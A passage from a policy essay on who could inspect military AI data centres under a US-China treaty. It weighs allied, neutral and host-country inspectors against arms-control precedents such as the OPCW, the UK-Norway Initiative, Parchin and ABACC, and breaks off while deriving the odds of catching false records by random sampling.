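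Allied inspectors could also see more. Under an agreement like the AUKUS one, a British engineer might read the full usage records of an American military data center, and perhaps watch tests of a secret model. A rival's inspector would see a short extract at best, so the British engineer would be more likely to notice if something was missing. The Pentagon would still worry about leaks, but much less than with a Chinese inspector, because Britain can prosecute its engineer and has its own secrets at stake.

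It also makes sense to begin with allies, because mistakes would do less harm. Nobody knows how long it would take to reconcile a month of chip records or how much an inspector would learn by accident. Britain and the United States could find out by inspecting each other's computers, and they would then have procedures ready if talks with China succeeded.

Beijing would have little reason to believe allied inspectors' reports. Australia will depend on American and British submarine technology for decades, and either supplier can end the 2024 agreement with a year's notice. An Australian inspector who found an illegal training run in Nevada would know that reporting it could damage her own country's defenses. She might report it anyway, but Chinese officials could not count on that. The problem would be worse for inspections of Chinese programs, because China's only formal treaty ally is North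 Korea, and Washington would not accept a North Korean inspector's assurances about the PLA.

An allied inspectorate could therefore check an agreement among allies, or help Washington show its partners that it was keeping its side of a wider agreement. To satisfy China, the arrangement would have to admit someone China trusts.

### Rewriting the AUKUS agreement for a Chinese inspector

In a hypothetical case, the three AUKUS governments adapt their 2021 agreement to cover chip counts and usage records at military data centers, and a Chinese engineer then asks to inspect one of these centers in the United States. The table lists the relevant clauses in order.

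| Clause | What it requires now | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Article I | The parties contribute to one another's defense, and each shares only what it judges safe to share | Drop the defense condition and turn the option to share into a duty |
| Article V | Information stays within the three countries' control | Allow agreed findings to go to Beijing |
| Article VI | No disclosure to other countries, international bodies or their citizens | Add an exception for inspectors, as the 2024 text permits if all three governments agree in writing |
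| Technical annex, section I | All three governments approve each participant in advance | Nothing, though any of them could reject her |
| Security annex, section I | The government providing access clears her after an investigation | Replace the clearance with a permit for listed facts |
| Security annex, section IV | Her own government vouches for her in writing | Nothing, though the letter would carry little weight |
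| Security annex, section V | Security staff visit one another's agencies | Delete it, or limit visits to the places where inspectors keep their records |

Most of the changes are short and easy to draft. The most important is to Article I, which now says that each government "may" share information if it decides that doing so is safe. An American official could therefore refuse any request without breaking the agreement. Allies can accept this because they want to cooperate, but an inspector needs a right to see particular records even when the host would rather not show them. The AUKUS agreement protects secrets after a government has chosen to share them, but an inspection treaty would also have to limit a government's freedom to refuse.

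The clearance rule would be the hardest to fix. If China joined as a full party, the 2024 wording would let Chinese authorities decide first on the engineer's access, because their government would be receiving the information. American officials would then have to find that her access did not endanger US national security, and a Chinese certificate of her loyalty would not help them do so.

### An inspection-only clearance

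Rivals might instead issue each other's inspectors an equal number of much narrower, inspection-only clearances. Each would give a named person access only to a specified site and list of facts, until a set expiry date. It would be closer to a disclosure authorization with an identity check than to an ordinary clearance, because it would not certify that the holder was loyal to the host.

Section 2164 of title 42, printed with the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, already lets the president share nuclear weapons information with military partners that contribute to the common defense. In 1994 Congress added a power without that condition, which lets the president authorize the release of Restricted Data to "another nation" if it is necessary for "the verification of a treaty". The president must first find that the release would serve the security of both countries and would not create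 an unreasonable risk, and the two governments must sign a formal agreement. This goes further than the disclosure authorizations that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues to IAEA inspectors, which never cover Restricted Data. Most AI secrets are not Restricted Data, so a president would face fewer statutory limits in sharing them.

Another American law offers a way to screen the inspectors. In December 2024 Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the working areas of nuclear weapons laboratories. The government can waive the ban for an individual under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. Officials first check what American intelligence and the FBI know about the visitor, and they must find no military or intelligence ties that she had failed to report. An inspector from a rival country could pass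 this check if she disclosed any such ties. But officials must also certify that she will see no classified information, so an inspection-only clearance would have to combine this screening with the 1994 power to share secrets.

Washington and Moscow came close to an agreement of this type. In May 1995 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to exchange detailed figures on their nuclear warheads and weapons material, and to let each other monitor stores of material from dismantled weapons. The *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1995) committed them to sign, "in the shortest possible time", an agreement protecting the information, which had to be in force before they exchanged anything.

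It never was. Russia broke off the talks late that year, and Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords* reported soon afterwards that the two sides had made no progress on the legal agreement. Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* gives three reasons, from the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn. Russia had a long tradition of secrecy, many American officials were just as unwilling to open their own sites, and the United States offered Russia little in return. The last may be the easiest to fix. In a separate deal to buy uranium from Russian warheads, a $100 million advance payment helped persuade Russia to accept closer American monitoring.

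The failure is discouraging for an agreement with China now, because relations between the two countries were unusually good in 1995 and American law had just been changed to allow the exchange. The two governments did succeed with a narrower exchange. In December 1994 they signed *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an agreement to share experience in preventing accidents and keeping warheads secure. Each side benefited when the other did this well, whereas stockpile figures could help an enemy plan an attack.

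One objection to an inspection-only clearance is that the host could not punish an inspector who told her government more than the permit allowed. The main deterrent would be reciprocity. Beijing would want the Americans inspecting the PLA to keep its secrets, but this would deter leaks only while each side had about as much to lose.

Congress would also be wary. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* (2025), even the IAEA may not inspect a nuclear weapons laboratory until the energy secretary certifies that its inspectors will see no Restricted Data. The law on foreign visitors exempts IAEA inspections and some exchanges under treaties against the spread of weapons, but lawmakers have not yet made an exception for inspectors who would be shown secrets.

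The main difficulty is that inspectors may need a clearance only where granting one would be unsafe. In an American trial in the late 1960s, inspectors watched workers take apart 40 real nuclear warheads and 32 fakes, with wide access and no attempt to hide anything. The government concluded that such access would reveal classified information, but that redesigned buildings and equipment could protect it. Once the host has made those changes, a visitor learns little that is secret and hardly needs a clearance. Hafemeister makes a similar point about devices that block secret measurements, which seem to remove the need for a formal agreement to share them.

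The idea is most useful for cases between those two. Suppose the records of a military data center show three weeks of heavy computing that the declared work does not explain, and the host insists it was a cryptography project. Counting chips would not show whether that was true, and giving an inspector access to the whole building would reveal far too much. One Chinese engineer with a permit for those three weeks might read the relevant job records in a guarded room, take nothing away, and tell Beijing whether she believed the explanation. She would also learn something about an American cryptography project, and the United States could decide case by case whether ending the suspicion was worth that.

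## Inspectors from neutral countries

A neutral inspector is a citizen of neither the United States nor China. A Swiss engineer counting chips in an American military data center would not be working for Beijing, and her country would not depend on American submarines. Each government might still doubt her, but neither could dismiss her as the other's agent simply because of her passport.

Switzerland could send an inspector as one of its own officials, or an international body could hire and pay her. A Swiss official would return to a ministry that may want favors from Washington or Beijing, but Swiss courts could punish her if she leaked. An international employee would have no ministry expecting her report, though her employer could do little more than dismiss her for leaking. The UN switched from the first arrangement to the second for its inspectors in Iraq after the spying scandal of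 the 1990s.

Working for an international body does not by itself make someone neutral. The IAEA has about 870 safeguards staff from nearly 100 countries, and about 275 of them regularly carry out inspections. Its member states include both the United States and China. An AI treaty would need a rule like the one in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which keeps nationals of the accusing and inspected states off an inspection team.

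The main argument for an international staff is credibility. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a Uppsala University study of past arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They also find that treaties with many members use inspectors from such a secretariat far more often than treaties between two states, so the precedent is weaker for a deal between Washington and Beijing alone.

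### Secrecy without a national clearance

International inspectorates have their own rules for protecting a host's secrets. The IAEA's safeguards rules (2026) restrict secrets to those who need to know them, without relying on security clearances. Staff may share a secret they learn only with the Director General and with colleagues he authorizes because their duties require it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW's secretariat sends member states the name, nationality, rank and qualifications of each proposed inspector. Each state has 30 days to respond, and can have its own security service check the names in that time. An inspector may not work in a country that rejects her.

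The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets the secrecy rules for OPCW staff. Every job description specifies which confidential information the holder may see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose secrets to unauthorized people has no end date. They may not tell any government, including their own, what they learn about another member state. The OPCW itself grants permission to see a state's confidential information, which it calls "clearance", and the annex requires no background investigation.

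On site, inspectors may request only what they need and may not record unrelated secrets. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) has three classification levels, Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, and the state that supplies a document chooses its level. The most sensitive papers, such as site plans and process diagrams, can stay at the plant, where inspectors read them during the visit. The host can refuse access to secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it must demonstrate compliance and may not use secrecy to hide a violation.

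A military data center could adopt nearly all of this, including the host's right to reject any inspector it suspected of ties to the other side. Even neutral Switzerland keeps similar control at home. Under its *Safeguards Ordinance* (2021), a government office decides whether IAEA inspectors may see sensitive information, after consulting whoever controls the site.

Inspectors who leak face much weaker penalties than people who hold a clearance. The OPCW can discipline an employee, and in serious cases its head can waive her immunity so that a court can try her, but a government would first have to take her into custody. The organization accepts no liability for leaks by its staff. In 2021 Iran complained that leaks of confidential information, or unauthorized access to it, had troubled its cooperation with the IAEA for two decades. Iran had its own reasons to discredit the agency, but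 journalists do regularly quote confidential IAEA reports soon after member states receive them. An inspector's secrecy agreement cannot stop a diplomat from leaking those reports.

The right to reject inspectors can also be abused. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. The rules allowed this, but the agency protested that it would seriously hamper its work.

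### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway have tested how much a foreigner without a security clearance can usefully see. In 2007, experts from Britain's defense ministry and its Atomic Weapons Establishment began working with four Norwegian laboratories to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that a nuclear power had dismantled a warhead. The non-governmental organization VERTIC took part as an independent observer. It was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had collaborated on the problem. Norway is a NATO member and so not neutral, but like most neutral countries it has no nuclear weapons, and it is not allowed to learn how to make them.

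The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the design of a mock inspection. The planners invented a treaty between two fictional countries, Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which did not. Torland declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invited Luvania to check the dismantlement of one. To avoid leaking real weapons knowledge, the UK and Norway swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear hosts at a mock laboratory in Norway, and Britons played the inspectors from Luvania. A source of radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb's plutonium core.

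After a preparatory visit in December 2008, the inspectors monitored the dismantlement over several days in June 2009. At agreed stages the hosts presented the core in a sealed container, and each night they locked it in a store that the inspectors had secured against tampering.

The hosts used managed access throughout. They asked for each inspector's résumé in advance, took away phones and watches, issued fresh clothing and searched the inspectors with a metal detector. Guards escorted them past covered equipment and areas marked off-limits. The hosts supplied and operated all the instruments in the secure area, and they read the inspectors' numbered notepads before releasing the notes.

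Some of the inspectors' methods did not depend on trusting their hosts. They checked the rooms for hidden radioactive material before and after the work. They mixed glitter into glue on the hosts' seals, which gave each seal a random pattern that was hard to copy, and used their own software to compare photographs of the patterns in an office outside the secure area. They also used an information barrier, a device the two countries had designed together to measure a secret object without revealing the measurements. It showed only a green light if the container held the declared radioactive material or a red light if it did not, then deleted the measurements.

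The inspectors had high confidence that the object they followed had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had given away nothing sensitive. But the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken unsupervised measurements. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, the vehicles were almost impossible to seal, and covered tools could have concealed stolen material. The hosts also realized that answers that were harmless individually might together reveal a secret.

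The most serious gap was at the start, because nothing the inspectors did could prove that the first container held an Odin bomb. The participants called this the initialization problem. Someone inspecting an AI program could have the same difficulty, since she might accurately track a set of computer records from one office to the next without knowing whether they described the model the army was really using.

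In the next exercise, in December 2010, the countries took their natural roles, with Norway inspecting and the United Kingdom hosting. The Norwegians, some of whom had worked as OPCW inspectors, visited a mock storage building at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), the planners told the British hosts to put security first and not to volunteer help. The hosts admitted four inspectors at a time for at most 75 minutes and refused to provide maps. The Norwegians thought the time limit applied only to the room with the container, but the hosts also counted time in the changing area, so the inspectors spent much of the visit putting on protective clothes.

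The visitors achieved their formal goals but had little confidence in what they had learned. They could not work out how someone might remove material from the building. The hosts would not describe how the container was built, so the visitors could not judge whether seals would protect it. The planners had deliberately made the hosts difficult, but they had also changed the site and the roles, so the difference from 2009 may have more than one cause. Still, the most likely explanation is that a host can obey every agreed rule while its inspectors learn almost nothing.

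*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) concluded that foreigners, including people from countries without nuclear weapons, could enter sensitive sites without compromising national security. It advised governments to ask why each fact was classified, since they might safely exchange some secrets, such as details of a building's guards and locks, if they adjusted their security to compensate. It also recommended settling procedures well before any visit, because a nervous host will restrict everything if the inspection is improvised.

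Britain and Norway have since continued this work with Sweden and the United States (Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD*, 2018). Norway's nuclear safety authority, DSA (2024), described an exercise in which about 40 participants at an American weapons laboratory in New Mexico practiced continuously monitoring sites to detect secret production. This is closer to what an AI treaty would require than watching a single bomb.

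### How neutral supervision failed in Korea

All these exercises took place between friends. In Korea, enemies who had just stopped fighting tried neutral inspectors, and each side chose its own.

The armistice of July 27, 1953 barred both sides from bringing in more troops or new types of weapons. They could replace worn-out equipment one for one, but only through ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to watch the ports and investigate reported violations elsewhere. The UN Command, which led the forces defending the South, proposed Sweden, Switzerland and Norway as members. The Communist side proposed Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, whose pilots had secretly been fighting American aircraft over Korea. The two sides settled the dispute by dropping Norway and the Soviet Union. They defined a neutral nation as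 one whose combat forces had not taken part in the war, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

The commission therefore had two members from each list, and either pair could block the other. Inspection teams were also split evenly. The Swedes and Swiss complained that they saw little of what entered the North, and the Poles and Czechoslovaks opposed inspections there that the UN Command wanted. The South Korean government regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak officers as spies, and crowds demonstrated against them.

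In June 1956 the UN Command ended the inspections in the South, and the commission withdrew its teams to the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. A year later the UN Command announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. A few Swiss and Swedish officers still serve on the southern side of the border.

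Better inspectors might not have saved the ban, because both sides wanted to modernize their forces. But each side had picked half of the commission and could expect that half to side with it, which made the commission useless as a judge. The OPCW's procedure avoids this problem, because a state can reject a candidate but cannot appoint one. For an AI treaty, the secretariat could propose a long list of inspectors and let each rival strike out a fixed number of names, so that neither could reject everyone competent.

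### Assessors who pass out one bit

Harack and colleagues propose a stricter use of neutral people. They imagine a data center in a neutral country, which both rivals have checked and continue to monitor. Software would do most of the checking there. People would help while the software was immature, or when it flagged a problem or one state challenged a result. A dispute would go roughly as follows:

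1. The inspected state brings the disputed material, such as the training records of a military model, into the center.
2. It agrees, through a secure voting system, to the parts or summaries that a human assessor may open.
3. She examines them on the center's computers and answers each agreed question with a single bit, meaning yes or no. Both states receive the answer, perhaps by a signal as simple as a flag that observers can see from outside.
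4. She then accepts restrictions that depend on how much she saw. A moderate version would ban her for some years from working for any government or major AI company. In an extreme version, she would live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks, with the inspected state checking that they stayed that way.

Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, so nobody could smuggle out a model's weights that way. But a single answer can still reveal a secret if the question is specific enough. An answer to "Does this model choose targets for submarines?" would give away something valuable. The host would have to approve the questions as well as the files.

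The assessor is a larger risk than the computer used for a test, because operators can wipe the computer's memory afterward but not the assessor's. The proposal therefore includes bans and isolation. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version of their proposal is "unworkable in most potential scenarios" and would reserve it for a dispute that might otherwise end an important agreement. To make the years of restriction less wasteful, they suggest that assessors see the most sensitive material first and do routine work afterward.

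They also doubt that people could add much when there is a huge amount of evidence. Nobody can read a training data set of many terabytes, so a human assessor would mostly be repeating her tools' output. She might do better with a short document, such as a plan for how a model will be used, where her judgment matters more than how much she can read.

The proposal has another difficulty that the UK-Norway exercises did not. Inspectors in those exercises wrote reports on what they had checked and where they were unsure. A one-bit verdict contains no reasons, so a government that receives an unwelcome answer can only decide whether to believe the person who gave it. A panel would make the verdict more credible, but each added assessor increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each assessor has a one in ten chance of being secretly bribed or coerced, independently of the others.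 With three assessors and a majority vote, the chance of a corrupt majority falls to 3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³, or about 3%, but the chance that at least one is corrupt, and might leak what she saw, rises to 1 − (0.9)³, or about 27%.

### Know-how that travels home

Neutral inspectors could also spread dangerous knowledge to countries that did not have it. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory would take what she learned to a state that already had advanced AI, but a Brazilian or Swiss inspector might bring her country its first detailed knowledge of how to build a powerful cyber weapon, which neither the United States nor China would want.

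Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bar nuclear powers from helping non-nuclear countries, even allies, make nuclear weapons, and bar those countries from seeking or receiving such help. The ban shaped the British and Norwegian work, including the choice of roles and the use of cobalt, and it is why a Norwegian could never have inspected a real warhead up close. No comparable treaty covers AI, so an agreement that invited third countries into secret laboratories would need a similar ban of its own.

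Such a ban would be harder to rely on, because much of what makes AI powerful is easy to carry away. A method for training a model with less computing power might fit on a page. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that better algorithms may sharply increase what a given amount of computing can do. If so, an inspector who remembered one good method could help her country do much more with its modest supply of chips.

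A neutral country that learned secrets from its inspector would still need chips to use them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield points out that the supply of chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear technology. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Difficulty getting chips could therefore hold the country back, as difficulty getting plutonium holds back a country that knows how a bomb works. Belfield concedes that his case for controlling AI through chips would weaken if algorithms improved a great deal.

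The objection hardly applies when inspectors count chips or read usage records, but it is serious when they examine code, training data or test results. An international employee is safer for that work than an official on loan. The OPCW's rules forbid its staff to brief any government, while a ministry that lends an official will expect to hear what she learned.

### Expertise and pay

Few people understand the largest AI systems well enough to catch a determined cheat, and most of them work for companies in the rival countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers developing the most advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control has usually recruited from fields with few private employers, so it has not had to compete on salary.

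Retention would be a problem too. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it loses expertise as a result. An AI inspector who left after seven years could take a job at a company she had inspected. The work bans that Harack and colleagues propose would prevent this, but they would make the inspector's job much less attractive to anyone with other offers.

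High salaries could solve part of the problem. Paying 200 inspectors $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, and Belfield expected in 2024 that a single advanced training run would soon cost billions. Governments serious about a treaty could afford this, but AI inspectors would earn several times as much as colleagues who inspect nuclear plants, and some member states would object.

Many of the inspectors would not need to be top engineers. Someone who knows data centers can count chips, check seals and compare power bills with declared activity. Top engineers are scarce, but a few dozen might be enough to design the checks and judge models. Even they would have to keep learning, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities turn over every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

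### Dependence on one rival's chips

A militarily neutral country can still depend on one of the rival powers for its computers. The United States and its partners control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, and the US government uses export rules to decide who gets them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took full effect. Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether a Swiss inspector would report an American violation while her government was negotiating for chips.

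Some proposals would make neutral countries more dependent on the countries that supply advanced chips. Belfield suggests allowing only countries with AI rules certified by an international agency to import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, but if the United States and its allies ran the scheme, China would see every neutral member as their customer. Neutral countries can also give up their neutrality. Sweden, which the UN Command chose as a neutral supervisor of the Korean armistice, joined NATO in 2024.

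Many countries that buy American chips sell more goods to China than to the United States, so offending either would hurt them. A government under pressure from both may prefer an honest report to a false one favoring one side, which the other could expose. An inspector employed by an international body is harder for her government to influence than an official on loan, because it cannot recall her, though it can still put pressure on her family or her later career.

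Rivals could reduce the risk further by mixing inspectors from countries that lean in different directions, so that a false report would require, for instance, a Singaporean and a Brazilian to agree on the same lie. Both sides would need to accept every inspector, unlike the members of the Korean commission, and each inspector should be free to publish a dissent. Expertise would be the hardest thing to find. The international network of government AI testing institutes has the most relevant experience outside the companies, but it consists largely of American allies and partners, and a Chinese official could reject most of its staff for the same reason he would reject an Australian.

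## Host-country inspectors under international supervision

A government that will not show a secret program to any foreigner, however neutral, can still use host-national inspectors, who are its own cleared citizens. An international body would decide what to check, choose the samples and watch as much of the work as the host allowed.

Suppose the United States has to show China that a military data center in Nevada trained no model above the agreed limit. The international body picks 300 computing jobs at random from the site's log. An American engineer with a top secret clearance looks up each one in a guarded room and writes down whether it was within the limit. The body's staff wait next door, collect her form and send the result to both governments.

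American clearance law presents few obstacles to this arrangement. Investigators have already vetted the engineer, and the treaty work would give her a need-to-know. Her answers might be secret, but a disclosure authorization could cover 300 yes-or-no answers much more easily than the files behind them. She could also see more of the program than any foreigner, since whatever she learned would stay in a country that already knew it. A Swiss inspector might see a power bill, while the American could read the training code or watch a targeting system at work.

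The difficulty with using host-country inspectors is that Beijing would have to believe them. The nuclear test-ban treaty bars nationals of the inspected state from its inspection teams, presumably because other members would not trust their findings.

### Iranian technicians at Parchin

The best-known trial of this idea took place in September 2015 at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had once used a building there for explosives experiments related to a nuclear bomb. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), member states had told the agency that in 2000 Iran installed a large cylinder there designed to contain the blast from up to 70 kg of high explosives. The agency first asked to see the building in February 2012. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran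 altering the building's walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground over a wide area.

In July 2015, on the day Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran and the IAEA agreed on terms for a visit to Parchin. IAEA inspectors normally take environmental samples themselves by wiping surfaces with small fabric squares, which laboratories then examine for nuclear material. At Parchin, Iranian technicians did the wiping. The Associated Press reported the plan that August, based on a confidential draft, and the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, objected the next day to suggestions that he had handed the inspection over to Iran. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, Amano (2015) called the arrangement technically sound and consistent with long practice.

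The agency defended the sampling again after it received the samples. In *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Amano confirmed that Iranians had taken the swipe samples, but under the agency's "responsibility and monitoring". In *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, Varjoranta (2015) counted 12 elements in the process, including the choice of spots, the equipment and the chain of custody, and said that Iranians had taken part in only one. The agency had worked this way with more than 40 countries. The monitoring included video, still cameras and GPS tracking, according to the Associated Press' *UN agency* (2015). Olli Heinonen, who had once held Varjoranta's job, told the Associated Press that he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had collected the samples. Three Republican congressmen complained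 that Iran had won a right to "self-inspect".

Accounts differ on whether any IAEA inspector was present for the work at Parchin. Western diplomats had said that IAEA experts would observe it, according to Murphy and Nasralla's Reuters report, *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*. Iran's atomic energy agency said that none had been present. *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, also describes Iranians working under the inspectors' direction without inspectors present.

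The inspectors' presence matters because one of the better defenses of letting Iranian technicians take the samples assumed it. Rauf (2016), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, argued in *Environmental Sampling in Iran* that the technicians could take the swipes without compromising the result if inspectors stood in direct line of sight. Inspectors would then seal the bags and could leave one in Iran as a control in case of a dispute. Several laboratories would analyze the others, and their results would have to match. Rauf's innocent explanation for Iran's request was that inspectors sometimes carry nuclear traces on their clothes from an earlier visit elsewhere.

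Iran had said that the building always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratories found no trace of them. They did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. New satellite images supported the earlier reports of a large cylinder at the site in 2000. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, but it could not establish what had happened inside. It said that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" the agency's work. The agency's board closed the matter on December 15, 2015.

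Iranians had therefore collected evidence against their own country, which is the best argument for the method. But Iran had had three years to clean the building, and no inspector wiped the same walls for comparison, so nobody knows whether the agency's staff would have found more. In *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), published by the Washington think tank FDD, Heinonen complained that the agency had not reported asking for new samples, the usual next step after an inconclusive result. A later FDD monograph (2017) argued that the weak terms had also made it harder for inspectors to go back.

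The method may work less well for computer records than for uranium. The Parchin samples left Iran in sealed bags for laboratories that Iran did not control. Rauf held that no state could be confident of removing every trace of nuclear material from a place where it had used some, because laboratories can detect billionths of a gram. In the Nevada data center, only the engineer's answers would leave the guarded room, so the body would have no sample to retest. A closer equivalent to the swipe sample would be a reading from a sealed power meter, which an American could collect but could not easily fake.

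### Euratom and ABACC

The complaint about self-inspection is much older than Parchin. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had sent its own inspectors to its members' civilian nuclear plants since around 1960. When governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, Euratom's members wanted these inspections to count. The Soviet Union, which worried most about West Germany, objected that a group of NATO allies would be inspecting itself.

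Under the compromise, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA checked their findings. The two organizations signed an agreement in 1973 that took effect in 1977. At first, IAEA inspectors often watched Euratom inspectors work or repeated their measurements. In 1992 the organizations agreed to share equipment and stop sending two inspectors where one was enough, but the IAEA still had to reach its own conclusions.

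Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission and come from many countries, so they are not quite host nationals. Even so, the Soviet Union would not rely on their findings without a second inspectorate. Euratom also offers no precedent for host-side inspection of a military program, because its founding treaty exempts nuclear material set aside for defense. Its inspectors can examine France's civilian plants but not its warheads.

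Argentina and Brazil went further by having their inspectors check each other's nuclear plants, including an enrichment laboratory that the Brazilian navy runs. The inspectors work through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries created in July 1991. Both had run secretive nuclear programs under military governments, and neither had yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments lend ABACC most of these inspectors for particular visits, and they spend the rest of the year in their national jobs. The IAEA also inspects the plants under an agreement that took effect in 1994.

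ABACC has not reported any diversion of material. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, accepted a regional system of this kind as a provisional substitute for a stricter IAEA protocol that Brazil had declined to sign. But the IAEA did not rely on ABACC alone. In 2004 it argued with Brazil over panels that hid the centrifuges at a new enrichment plant in Resende, which Brazil said were there to protect its technology. The two sides settled on terms that let inspectors see more of the pipes and connections but not the centrifuges.

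Under ABACC, Brazilians inspect Argentina's nuclear sites and Argentines inspect Brazil's, which is nearly the opposite of the self-inspection it is sometimes said to model. Brazil trusts its inspectors' reports on Argentina because they are loyal to Brazil, but the same kind of loyalty would keep a Chinese engineer out of the Nevada data center. The two countries could accept mutual inspection because their rivalry was ending. Elected presidents had replaced the generals and had toured each other's secret plants in 1987 and 1988. Washington and Beijing would need similar trust before they could copy the arrangement.

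### Who could do the work now

The United States already employs people who could act as host-national inspectors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and CAISI works on evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so at least some of the people involved must hold clearances. But the agreements concern the companies' models and give CAISI no right to see how the armed forces use them.

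CAISI's standing within the government is also uncertain. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that the June 2026 executive order on testing models lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models to cover, while CAISI's parent agency need only be consulted. The NSA's staff hold high clearances and already help to secure military networks. Three nuclear weapons laboratories have classified facilities where their scientists could test models. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its inspectors would be reporting on their own employer.

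Auditors from the Government Accountability Office might be more credible. They work for Congress, many hold clearances, and they regularly criticize secret weapons programs. They have less experience with AI than CAISI's evaluators, so a mixed team might work better than either group alone.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry and tests companies' models by agreement. Its job advertisements have generally required basic vetting, with higher clearance for some posts. Staff with higher clearance could examine secret military work if the defense ministry invited them, but the institute has no legal power to demand entry. Its joint tests with the United States have been on commercial models.

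Three bills in Congress, none of which is law, would give evaluators a firmer legal footing. The draft SAFE AI Act and its two rivals would all have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act sponsors' announcement promises strong government oversight but does not mention clearances (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). One of the rival bills would rely on independent verification organizations that the new Commerce Department official would license (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026).

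Evaluators working under such a law could examine a company's model before the military received it, and might confirm its size or the results of a safety test. They would not see how an intelligence agency later adapted it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in Washington in November, comes closer to covering military use. It proposes placing federal examiners inside AI companies, and compares them to the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. It would also require independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions before deployment.

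Recruiting more cleared people would take time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) estimates that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Many AI experts in America are not citizens and cannot get either clearance. The government plans a reserve of vetted outside experts, which could help if it recruits them before a treaty requires them.

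China would have to nominate its own inspectors. It has universities and state institutes that test AI models, but none is known to have checked the PLA's systems and published what it found. Washington would probably doubt Chinese inspectors at least as much as Beijing doubted American ones.

### How many records to check

No inspector could read every record of a large data center, but she could learn a lot from a random sample. Let *p* be the share of records that are false and *n* the number she checks. Each check has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a true record, so the probability that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

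1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

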